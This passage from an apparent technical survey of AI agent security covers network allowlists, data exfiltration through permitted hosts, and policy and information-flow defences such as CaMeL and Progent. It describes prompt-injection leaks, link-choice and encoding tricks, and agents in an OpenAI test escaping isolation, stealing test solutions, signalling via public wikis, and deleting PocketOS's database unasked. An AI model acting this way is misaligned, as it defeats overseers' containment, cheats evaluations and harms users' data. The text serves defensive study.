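A wildcard allows access to a whole family of shared services instead of one. Suppose a company keeps files in Amazon's cloud storage and allows `*.amazonaws.com` so that its agent can reach them. Any other Amazon customer, including an attacker, can also create storage under that domain. PromptArmor recommends allowing the exact hostname of the company's own storage instead. That hostname may change when the company creates new storage, and much of a wildcard's appeal is that nobody has to update the rule.

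Software can reject the broadest wildcard patterns, but not all the dangerous ones. OpenShell refuses to load a policy that contains a bare `*` or `*.com`. Codex accepts a bare `*`, which opens every public host that no other rule denies, though its documentation advises narrower rules. Checking a pattern's form cannot distinguish a domain that belongs to one company from one that a cloud provider shares among all its customers, because the two patterns look alike. The operator has to know who can register names under the domain.

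Decryption helps when the service puts the customer's name in the URL path. GitHub does this for repositories, so a path rule could limit an agent to its own company's repositories. The early OpenShell policy for Git does not set this limit, because its pattern matches any repository on GitHub. A path rule does not help when only the access token identifies the customer, as in the Cowork leak.

### A permitted service that connects onward

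An allowlist also relies on permitted services not opening connections on the agent's behalf. These services can be on the same machine. On a Mac, a user can let Claude Code's sandboxed commands connect to other local programs. Anthropic warns that a local program that requires no login, such as a debugger, can then act for the command outside the sandbox. Codex's proxy blocks local and private addresses by default, even when an allowed hostname leads to one. Remote services can pose the same problem, and the proxy that Anthropic built after the Cowork leak blocks requests whose headers would make Anthropic's servers fetch something themselves.

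In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a permitted service. OpenAI (2026) was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual refusals reduced and without the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its products. The tests ran in an isolated environment with network access only for installing software packages, through an internal service that fetched them from public registries and kept copies. The models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in this service to gain internet access, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that the service was JFrog's Artifactory.

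At the first step, the agents connected only to a destination that the network rule allowed. Even a flawless implementation of that rule would have let the connection through, so the network control had a semantic gap. The package service also had an enforcement bug, because it carried out requests that it should have refused.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* interprets the incident as a failure to apply established principles. Blocking direct connections did not achieve complete mediation, because the package service could still send internet requests for the agents that no one had authorised. The route meant for packages could also reach arbitrary sites, which gave the agents more access than their task required and so violated least privilege. The paper also identifies a breach of information flow, because all the test runs could write to the shared service and agents in supposedly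 isolated runs used it to communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the result a "message board" in one heading.

The paper uses this reading to answer the objection that capable models will always escape containment. It argues that the failures don't show containment to be inherently ineffective, because the boundary left out shared services and indirect routes. One incident can't establish that escape is inevitable, and the missing checks are specific enough to act on. For example, an operator could limit the package service's outgoing connections to named registries and give each test run its own copy of the service.

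The objection still has some force. Nobody outside the test had reported the vulnerability, so checking the service for known flaws would not have found it. OpenAI's first account also describes the models moving through its research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. Restricting the package service alone might not have prevented this. The paper acknowledges that containment is hard to build and validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services. OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls while the vulnerabilities were being fixed, and accepted slower research as a result.

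## Data leaving through permitted destinations

An agent can send private data to an outsider using only permitted hosts. An allowlist limits which services the agent may reach, but most of those services have many customers, and an attacker can be one of them, as happened in the Claude Cowork leak.

### One hostname, two accounts

Cowork runs its commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer. When Cowork was released in January 2026, a proxy blocked almost all connections from the virtual machine. One exception was Anthropic's API at api.anthropic.com, which Cowork needs. The same hostname serves the Files API, which stores an uploaded file in whichever account the request's access key belongs to.

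Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the leak with a folder of confidential property documents. Cowork followed hidden instructions in another document and used the attacker's access key to upload a loan estimate without asking the user for approval. The estimate contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

That demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to manipulate, but in a separate test it uploaded customer records in the same way. Later models resist better. Anthropic reports that planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. Operators therefore still have to plan for an agent that follows planted instructions.

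The attacker's upload and Cowork's normal requests went to the same hostname but carried different access keys. Anthropic's fix, the proxy that accepts only the virtual machine's own session token, therefore has to decrypt traffic to the API to check which key each request carries. The proxy rejects the attacker's key, so the upload never leaves the user's computer.

This check would not have worked on Anthropic's servers, because the attacker's upload looks the same there as a customer storing their own file. Both arrive with a valid key and go into the account that key belongs to. The upload is theft only because it began in someone else's Cowork session, and the server has no record of that. This information is available in the virtual machine, so Anthropic put the proxy there. However, a program that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

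The engineers called the allowlist entry for api.anthropic.com a capability grant, and it permitted file uploads to any Anthropic account. To review an entry properly, an operator has to consider what a stranger could do at that host, even if its owner is trustworthy.

### The report of October 2025

Anthropic had heard about this weakness before Cowork existed. On 25 October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attacker could use the Files API to steal data from claude.ai, the company's chat product. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains that the default network setting for claude.ai's code execution tool was called "Package managers only", but the first entry on its list was api.anthropic.com. In his demonstration, Rehberger stole the user's most recent conversation, and a single upload could hold up to 30 MB.

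Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it considered this a model safety issue. On 30 October it confirmed that such vulnerabilities were in scope and said it had closed the report because of a mistake in its process.

The leak needs both a model that obeys planted instructions and a route that lets the data out, so either label is partly right. But the label affects where engineers look for a fix, and "model safety issue" suggests more training. Rehberger instead blamed the default network configuration and proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic later built a similar rule for Cowork.

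That repair came after the public demonstration. PromptArmor wrote in January that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but had not fixed it. Shortly afterwards, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that the company was updating Cowork's virtual machine. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an attack that also used the Files API, in this case to steal private conversations from an ordinary claude.ai session with no added tools.

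### Other permitted routes

Some services, such as GitHub and npm, accept uploads that outsiders can read. PromptArmor argues that a leak like Cowork's could happen through any service that accepts authenticated writes, because an attacker can plant the credentials along with the instructions.

Other services, such as Google Forms and some old wiki software, accept data sent in a web address. In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI's agents made thousands of edits to public wikis in 2026 while apparently restricted to GET requests on most sites. Fortune (2026) reports that they used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. The agents were leaving each other answers to timed tasks, and no attacker had asked them to.

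DNS lookups carry less data at a time, but a DNS name can have up to 253 characters, which is enough for a password or an access key. Claude Code leaked secrets this way through a diagnostic command.

Some permitted sites also send the agent, or its data, somewhere else. A link on a trusted domain may redirect to an untrusted one. An egress proxy can catch this because the agent must open a second connection, but a tool that checks only the first address will miss it. Other sites fetch pages on a visitor's behalf. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI's agents made edits intended to turn a Wikipedia citation tool into a proxy for fetching data from other services, and that they tried unsuccessfully to use Wikimedia's note-taking tool in the same way.

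### Limiting an agent to known addresses

An agent can also leak data by choosing which of several harmless-looking pages to open. This method got past one of the strongest rules against leaking data through web addresses.

Developers can use Anthropic's web_fetch tool to let Claude retrieve web pages. When the tool was released in September 2025, it could fetch an address only if that address had already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message, a search result or a page fetched earlier. Claude could not fetch an address it had composed itself. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, considered this ban the most protective part of the design, because attackers usually ask a model to add private data to an address they control and then visit it.

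The rule is strong because it doesn't depend on recognising the data. An address with a secret attached is new to the conversation, so the tool refuses it however the agent encodes the secret. Willison saw a weakness in trusting user messages, since many applications paste text from strangers into them. But a stranger who writes an address before the conversation starts can't yet know the secret to put in it.

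In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul found a way around this. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how Paul built a site whose pages offered one link for each letter and persuaded Claude that it had to follow the links to find its user's profile. Every link was on a page Claude had already fetched, so every request complied with the rule. The order of the requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer.

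Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped web_fetch from following links inside fetched pages. The original code correctly enforced the written rule, which explicitly allowed those links. That rule was based on who had composed an address, but the leak depended on why the agent chose it. The stricter rule also blocks some useful work. For example, the agent can't follow a link from a news article to the court ruling it discusses unless the ruling also turns up in a search or the user supplies the address.

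OpenAI uses a different test, described in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026). An agent may automatically load an address only if that exact address is already in a web index built without access to users' conversations. Otherwise, the agent must try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI applies the same mechanism, called Safe Url, to its Deep Research tool and its Atlas browser.

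The index would stop an attacker from generating fresh addresses for each victim. But the attacker could publish a set of pages in advance and wait for the index to include them. Each address would then be public and contain nothing private, but the agent's choice among them could still reveal something about the user.

### How much a choice can reveal

A choice among N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of 26 links therefore conveys about 4.7 bits, and choosing one of 1,000 conveys about 10.

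Suppose the secret is a random 40-character access key made of upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits. Each character is one of 62 symbols, so the key holds

40 × log₂ 62 ≈ 238 bits.

With 26 links to choose from at each step, each request carries about 4.7 bits, so the agent needs 51 requests to send 238 bits. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Secret | Size | Requests with 2 links | Requests with 26 links | Requests with 1,000 links |
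|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 40-character key | 238 bits | 239 | 51 | 24 |
| Random six-digit code | 20 bits | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Going from 26 links to 1,000 only halves the number of requests needed to leak the key, because the information in each request grows with the logarithm of the number of links. Limiting the links per page therefore gives little protection. Limiting the number of fetches gives more, and web_fetch has a setting for this, which Anthropic's sample code sets to five. Five choices among 1,000 links carry about 50 bits, or about eight characters of the key. The attacker would still have to guess the other 32, which is infeasible. But two fetches are enough to leak the six-digit code, and one can reveal whether a company intends to accept a takeover offer.

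The limit also has to apply across all sessions in which the agent has access to the secret. If the count restarts with each session, an attacker who reaches the agent in five sessions can collect 250 bits, which is more than the key contains.

A more flexible approach is to estimate how much each output reveals and keep a running total. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built a prototype that can warn, edit or block as the total approaches a chosen budget. On 50 synthetic conversations in which attackers extracted credentials a little at a time, it caught attacks missed by detectors that examine one turn at a time. However, the true leak can exceed its estimates, which are capped at 4.09 bits per turn. A choice among 1,000 links can carry about 10 bits, so less than half of that would be counted. The prototype also excludes the arguments of tool calls, where an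 agent's choice of link would appear.

### Inspecting what leaves

Companies have long scanned outgoing traffic for sensitive content, a practice known as data loss prevention. A proxy that decrypts an agent's requests can do the same, searching for credential patterns, such as the fixed prefixes at the start of many access keys, or flagging long blocks of random-looking characters, which may be keys or encoded files. It can also refuse large uploads, but that helps only against bulk theft. The 238-bit key takes up about 30 bytes, a millionth of what one Files API upload could hold.

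Pattern matching has performed poorly in tests. Chauhan and Revankar compared several detectors on text from Qwen-7B, a small open model. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of leaks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. Simple text matching scored 0.51 and raised false alarms on 8% of harmless prompts. A detector that compared meanings scored 0.79 and raised false alarms on 9%.

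Chauhan and Revankar did much better with a probe that reads the model's internal activations, which scored 0.99 with 1.5% false alarms. But they tested it under laboratory conditions, where they knew where the credentials were in the text. An operator who rents a model through an API also usually has no access to its activations.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in web pages and ran an agent built on the same Qwen model 30 times with a keyword filter and 30 times with a filter for random-looking text. The keyword filter fired in 23% of runs and the other filter never fired, yet no data reached the attacker with either. We can learn little about the filters from this apparently more favourable result, because the agent can't have sent the secret in any run where the filter didn't fire and nothing leaked. The paper suggests that the model sometimes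 encoded the secret, but an encoded secret that evaded the filter would have shown up as a leak.

The second filter can also miss keys. It flags values of more than ten characters if their entropy, a measure of how varied the characters are, exceeds 4 bits per character. The sample key in the paper has an entropy of about 3.8, so it would pass. The filter would also miss a key sent in four-character fragments, which are too short for it to examine. In some of the study's other runs, which had no filters, the instructions told the agent to split a key this way. Splitting made the attack less reliable. When the instructions were in the body of a page, the share of runs in which any data reached the attacker fell from 100% to 77%.

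Encoding a secret defeats pattern matching because a pattern describes only one way of writing it. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested a guard that decodes common encodings before searching for the secret. The guard failed every time against ROT13, a substitution that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, because its designers had not included that encoding. The model could reliably produce five of the six encodings Rahman and Kim tried. Adding ROT13 to the guard's list would not stop an attacker from inventing another substitution.

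Anthropic's internal phishing exercise shows that agents will do this kind of encoding on request. A malicious prompt asked Claude Code to read cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

Blocking everything that looks encoded would also block many ordinary requests, because they contain compressed files, images or session tokens. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that exploits this by encoding a user's personal details and sending them as a parameter in what looks like a normal search request.

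Paraphrase is even harder to catch, because much confidential information can be worded in many ways. An agent that has read a price limit of €4,000,000 can tell a supplier that the company "could stretch to about four million", and a search for the original figure will miss the message.

A filter that recognised every sensitive document would still not have solved the Cowork problem. Cowork sends the contents of users' documents to Anthropic for the model to read, so a loan estimate in a request to api.anthropic.com is normal. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) argues that when an attacker hijacks an agent, the violation is "behavioral rather than content-based", and that the useful question is whether the agent should have taken the action. A filter would have had even less to examine in Paul's attack on web_fetch, because the requests contained only links that he had written himself.

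### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy below closes some routes and leaves others open.

| Remedy | Upload with an attacker's key | Public post from the user's own account | Form at a permitted host | Choice among links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the user's session token | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed if the form needs no login | Allowed |
| Permit exact resources instead of domains | Blocked only if the address identifies the account | Blocked if every permitted resource is private | Blocked unless the form is listed | Blocked unless the attacker can observe visits to the listed pages |
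| Limit the number of requests | First upload allowed | First post allowed | First submission allowed | Reduced to a few bits per request |
| Keep the secret away from the agent | Secret safe | Secret safe | Secret safe | Secret safe |

Binding requests to an identity suited Cowork because Anthropic runs both the product and the API, so it could issue a token and build a proxy that recognises it. A company whose agent uses ten outside services would need a similar check for each. It would also have to stop the agent from making files public under the company's own name.

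Restricting destinations has the best test results. An allowlist cut leaks to 0% in Rahman and Kim's experiments and blocked every attempt in Lan and colleagues' experiments. But both teams had the agent send the secret to a host that was clearly not on the list, so their results don't measure leaks through a permitted host. Rahman and Kim leave for later work the more realistic case, in which the agent must send a token to one host but not to another.

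Allowing only exact addresses narrows the gap further but is somewhat less convenient. OpenAI cautions that strict site lists produce frequent warnings and can train people to click through them. This is less of a problem for a coding agent that uses the same five repositories every day than for a research assistant that has to read whatever it finds.

Limits on requests have a similar problem. A research agent that opens 100 pages, choosing each from 26 links, could reveal 470 bits through its choices, almost enough for two of the 40-character keys. Lan and colleagues recommend combining per-session limits with checks that compare requests, which could expose a key sent in fragments, but they did not test either measure.

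An agent that never holds a secret can't leak it by any route, including those nobody has thought of. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token that Anthropic can revoke separately. Rahman and Kim tested a related design that splits the agent in two, so that the part exposed to the attacker's page doesn't have the secret. Leaks fell to 0% and the agent kept 90% of its usefulness. The part that holds the secret must still treat the other part's reports as untrusted. Anthropic warns that if an agent trusts a helper's output more than raw web content, planted instructions can influence it through the helper.

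Credentials are much easier to keep from an agent than documents are. An agent can use a password without reading it, as when Claude Code's proxy fills in a placeholder. But Cowork had to read the loan estimate, because the user had asked it to analyse the files in that folder.

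## What API-level policy observes

Anthropic had to check the token inside each request to fix the Cowork leak. A proxy that reads only hostnames cannot do this. API-level policy works at the service or at a gateway in front of it, where the whole request is readable. Its decisions can depend on the caller, the operation, the resource, the arguments and conditions such as the time of day.

For the staging agent, a storage provider might enforce this hypothetical rule:

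```
allow delete_volume(volume, keep_copy_days)
    if caller is "cleanup-agent"
    and volume.environment is "staging"
    and keep_copy_days >= 30
    and time is Monday to Friday, 09:00 to 17:00
refuse everything else
```

On Tuesday at 10:00, the agent asks to delete volume 17 and keep a copy for 30 days. The provider identifies the caller from its token and looks up the volume in its own records, which list it under staging. The request meets every condition in the policy, so the provider deletes the volume. A minute later the agent sends the same request for volume 22, and the provider refuses because its records list that volume under production.

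The rule is only as reliable as the records it uses. If the agent is also allowed to edit a volume's environment label, it can relabel volume 22 as staging and then delete it. Even if the labels are correct, the rule lets the agent delete volume 17, which may be the colleague's test database, since that database also belongs to staging.

### Token scopes and cloud permissions

Many services offer only coarser rules. When a user connects an agent to a service, the service typically issues a token with one or more scopes, which are named bundles of operations such as "read files" or "manage files". A scope often covers every file the user can reach and places no limits on arguments.

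Cloud permission systems allow finer control. In Amazon's, an administrator writes statements that allow or deny an identity certain operations on certain resources, with optional conditions such as a tag on the resource. The system refuses any operation that no statement allows, and a denial overrides any permission. Most of the rule above would fit this form, but an administrator can restrict an argument only if the provider has made it available as a condition. This precision makes policies hard to write. Willison (2025) admits in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that after two decades in application security he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system.

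Even a simple restriction can make a large difference. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can write to the live database. An expiry time limits how long a stolen token works, but it helps less against mistakes because an agent can delete a volume before its token expires.

### Gateways for tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting agents to tools. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The harness sends each call as a structured message. A gateway between the harness and the servers can apply one policy to many services.

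InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a sample gateway for agents that change a company's servers. The gateway first checks that a call has the right arguments, then adds the caller's identity and the time and passes everything to a separate policy engine. If the engine approves, the gateway queues the job for a short-lived program that makes the change; otherwise, it returns an error. One agent, "deploy-bot", may change only the development and staging environments, so the gateway accepts its staging request and refuses the same request for production. The agent never holds the credentials for the servers, because with them it could skip the gateway and call the servers directly.

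The sample policy also tries to block destructive plans, which it recognises by file names ending in "-destroy.plan". The name is only a convention, so a plan with a different name can still delete a database if someone has removed that database from the configuration. The policy also checks that a plan's fingerprint matches a registered plan, but InfoQ acknowledges that the sample code doesn't tie this fingerprint to what the program finally runs.

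### Rules for arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy system that checks the name and arguments of every tool call an agent makes. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as a number below a limit, a name on a list or text that fits a pattern. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

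In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The agent has to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. By then the policy lets the agent read the 20 latest emails and send Slack messages to that one account, but no rule allows it to send email. Progent therefore blocks the forwarding and returns an error that encourages the agent to continue with its task. The Slack message goes through, under a rule that fixes the recipient but accepts any text in the body.

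### From single calls to sequences

Two API calls that are harmless on their own can leak data when one follows the other. A stateful rule takes earlier calls into account. For example, enforcing "No external message after reading a confidential file" requires storing one fact, whether the agent has read such a file, as in the two-state monitor that Schneider described.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives a worked example using FIDES, a security component for its Agent Framework. An agent sorts bug reports for a public software project, and one report contains a planted instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. FIDES marks the session as untrusted when the agent reads the report, and as private when it reads the file. The commenting tool accepts only public material, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. A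 separate rule stops the agent from writing files while the session is untrusted.

The rule works even if the model follows the malicious instruction. It also stops the agent from posting "Thanks, we're looking into it", because the private mark applies to the whole session.

Information-flow control can be more precise because it labels each piece of data. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, each piece has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which may be a list of people allowed to read it. Anything the agent produces inherits the strictest combination of its sources' labels, and a policy engine checks the labels before each tool call.

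Suppose Alex asks an agent to answer unread emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see it, has asked about the figures. Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. A reply based on both may go only to people on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore can't send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply by itself. The example involves no attacker, and every email is genuine.

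### CaMeL, step by step

When a model reads all its material in one conversation, it is hard to tell which source influenced which output. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in March 2025, avoids this by keeping outside data away from the model that plans the work. Willison gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

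1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder. The planner hasn't seen the email, so nothing in it can add a step to the program.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan line by line, fetches the email and stores it in a variable. It records that the content came from an outside source.
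3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns Bob's address. The interpreter requires the answer to have the form of an email address and gives it the email's label, because one came from the other.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks whether the recipient is trusted. If the address is one the user's policy already trusts, it sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user.

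The labels close a gap in the design Willison proposed in 2023, which separated the two models but didn't track where values came from. In that design, an instruction planted in the email could make the second model return an attacker's address, and the agent would write to the wrong person even though it followed its plan exactly.

Labels also have to reflect the data that determines which steps run. For example, a plan might send "Please call me" only if a medical file contains a certain diagnosis. The message's arrival would then reveal the diagnosis, even though its text includes nothing from the file. *SPA* (2026), a related design, therefore gives every step inside a branch or loop the label of the data that determines whether it runs. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks these dependencies.

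Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which included a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it added the email to its plan. The remedy was to send data through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read.

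### Security and completed tasks

Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the set of test tasks that Ray also used, with little effect on ordinary work. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent with a different model and its own set-up, and 11.5% of attacks succeeded. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) used AgentDojo's tasks to test another kind of attack, which feeds the agent false data instead of instructions. The table compares Progent and CaMeL in the last two studies.

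| Attack and agent model | Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions, GPT-4.1 | None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| | Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| | CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| False data, GPT-5.2 | None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| | Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| | CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL is far more secure in both tests, but completes fewer than half as many tasks as an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reported similar results on AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. These results contradict the early impression in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL keeps "comparable task performance".

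CaMeL reduces task completion less with stronger models. On a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had switched off the rules about where data may go, so these losses come from planning in advance, which requires the planner to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it.

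Tasks are harder still when the agent discovers the steps as it works. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, an undefended agent completed 53.3% of them and an agent with Progent completed 6.7%. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of this comparison because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins.

The figures for planted instructions probably overstate how much protection these systems would add to a current agent, at least against standard attacks. GPT-5.2 followed only 0.2% of AgentDojo's planted instructions without any added defence. The results for false data are different, as the lower half of the table shows.

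Companies have begun to build information-flow control into products, mostly as an optional feature. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature. GitHub's MCP server can label what it returns, for example marking an issue in a public repository as public and untrusted. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, can enforce rules based on these labels, but only for selected GitHub tools and only if the user turns the feature on. In FIDES, a tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, so the omission weakens the protection without blocking anything. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

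### Purpose, target and truth

Even a policy that checks every argument of a call cannot directly observe the call's purpose. A gateway could require callers to state a reason, but the agent would write the reason itself.

The request also doesn't show whether the named resource is the one the user meant. InfoQ describes a company with a standby region, a second set of servers that takes over if the main one fails. An agent asked to cut costs notices that the region has no traffic and shuts it down. The call names real servers that the agent has permission to stop, and the damage appears only when the main region fails. An administrator could write a rule to protect standby regions, but would have to foresee the mistake and make sure every such region had the right tag.

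A permitted field can also contain something false. If a policy lets an agent pay a known supplier up to €5,000, a false invoice for €4,000 instead of €400 complies with the rule. In the tests with false data, Progent blocked attacks when a rule limited the argument that the attacker had corrupted, but more than a fifth of attacks still succeeded. CaMeL's strict mode stopped them all by keeping untrusted values, true or false, out of sensitive calls, which also helps to explain why so many ordinary tasks failed. It would have allowed a false figure from a source labelled "trusted".

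Free-text fields accept the widest range of content. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can stop this by checking where the text came from, provided the data is labelled correctly and the policy restricts who may receive it.

### Writing the policy

The right rule depends on the task. An agent needs to send email when the user asks it to update Alice, but not when the user asks it to summarise unread messages, which may contain a stranger's instructions. A fixed policy that allows email for the first task also allows it for the second, so the agent could send email on the stranger's instructions.

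A narrow policy blocks unusual but legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway with a strict list of permitted values on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The gateway blocked a genuine payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Both models in the test resisted every attack without the gateway, so on these tasks the gateway only made them less useful. The sample was small, with 20 task-attack pairs per model.

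People state requests and company rules in ordinary language, but a policy engine needs exact conditions. "Don't share sensitive data" leaves open what counts as sensitive and who counts as an outsider. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a formal translation of such a statement should permit and refuse the same actions as the original in every situation the agent could reach. No program can check this directly, because the original is ambiguous and any automatic judge of its meaning will sometimes be wrong. To make the problem easier, the paper suggests defining key terms in advance and restricting the language people use to write rules.

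Even a simple rule can change when it is written as code. InfoQ describes its sample policy as allowing changes from 9:00 to 17:00 UTC, but the code checks the hour in New York time. A policy engine would enforce the wrong hours without reporting an error.

For each task, Progent has a model write an initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. This initial policy alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. A logic solver then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. Progent automatically applies changes that allow no new calls and requires approval for the rest.

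In the Slack example, the update limits messages to the user's own account. This only narrows the policy, so it takes effect immediately. A planted instruction might lead the model to propose a rule for sending email, but the solver would detect the new permission. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues approved them all automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

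However, the solver compares one policy with another, not with what the user wanted. If the model misreads the staging request and its first policy lets the agent delete any volume, every later policy that keeps this permission passes the check. Similar names can also mislead the model. In a second benchmark, where Progent reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%, most of the attacks that still succeeded involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

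### Label explosion

When a language model combines several sources, a label system usually has to treat the output as depending on all of them. Labels therefore accumulate until nearly everything carries every restriction, a problem known as label explosion or label creep. After Alex's agent has read both emails, even a reply to Priya that repeats only her own figures has the label {Alex}, so the agent needs approval to send it.

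*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) simulates how the arrangement of agents affects the spread of sensitive-data labels. The simulation divided tasks of 20 tool calls among several agents and counted the calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had been exposed to it. When four of the calls introduced sensitive data, the share of affected calls was about 5 percentage points higher with a central coordinator than with direct links between agents. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them both slowed the spread, but no arrangement stopped it entirely. Linking all agents directly also makes monitoring harder, because the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. The simulation ran no language models, so it measures how far labels spread but not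 how many real tasks would fail.

Another approach is to keep sensitive material out of the conversation until the agent needs it. FIDES, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), stores a tool's result in a variable if reading the result would add a restriction to the conversation. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. This doesn't help when the agent has to read the contents to choose its next step.

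A system can also estimate which sources influenced a call. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels in one test, with a miss rate of 3.9% per run. Estimation loses some of the certainty that makes labels attractive, because a missed influence can let restricted data through.

The traditional response is controlled release. Declassification permits a specified release of sensitive data, and endorsement lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. *APPA* (2026) lets software relabel data while the agent works, but only up to a limit set in advance. A sample Microsoft policy for workplace chat lets an agent post confidential text if nothing untrusted has influenced the call, or if everyone in the channel already has permission to read the text. Otherwise the user has to decide, so a planted instruction can't trigger the release by itself.

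Allowing exceptions can restore much of the lost usefulness. Hempel and colleagues tested their own monitor, which controls an agent from outside its virtual machine, with and without a second model to rule on uncertain actions. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with the second model, but only 42.7% when the monitor refused every uncertain action, with no measurable gain in security. The second model can still make mistakes. In a test where attackers adapted their instructions to the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, mainly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document.

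A weakness of human approval is that people who see many requests tend to accept them, as Claude Code's permission prompts showed. Labels can at least make a request more specific. Microsoft's sample policy requires approval only when a message would reach someone who isn't allowed to read it. The prompt lists those people, but by user ID, so Alex might approve the message without realising that one of the IDs is Marco's.

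## Destructive and unauthorised calls that every permission allows

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and customers. The agent's access token permitted the deletion, so PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, carried it out. Neither company reports an attacker, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

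### Nine seconds at PocketOS

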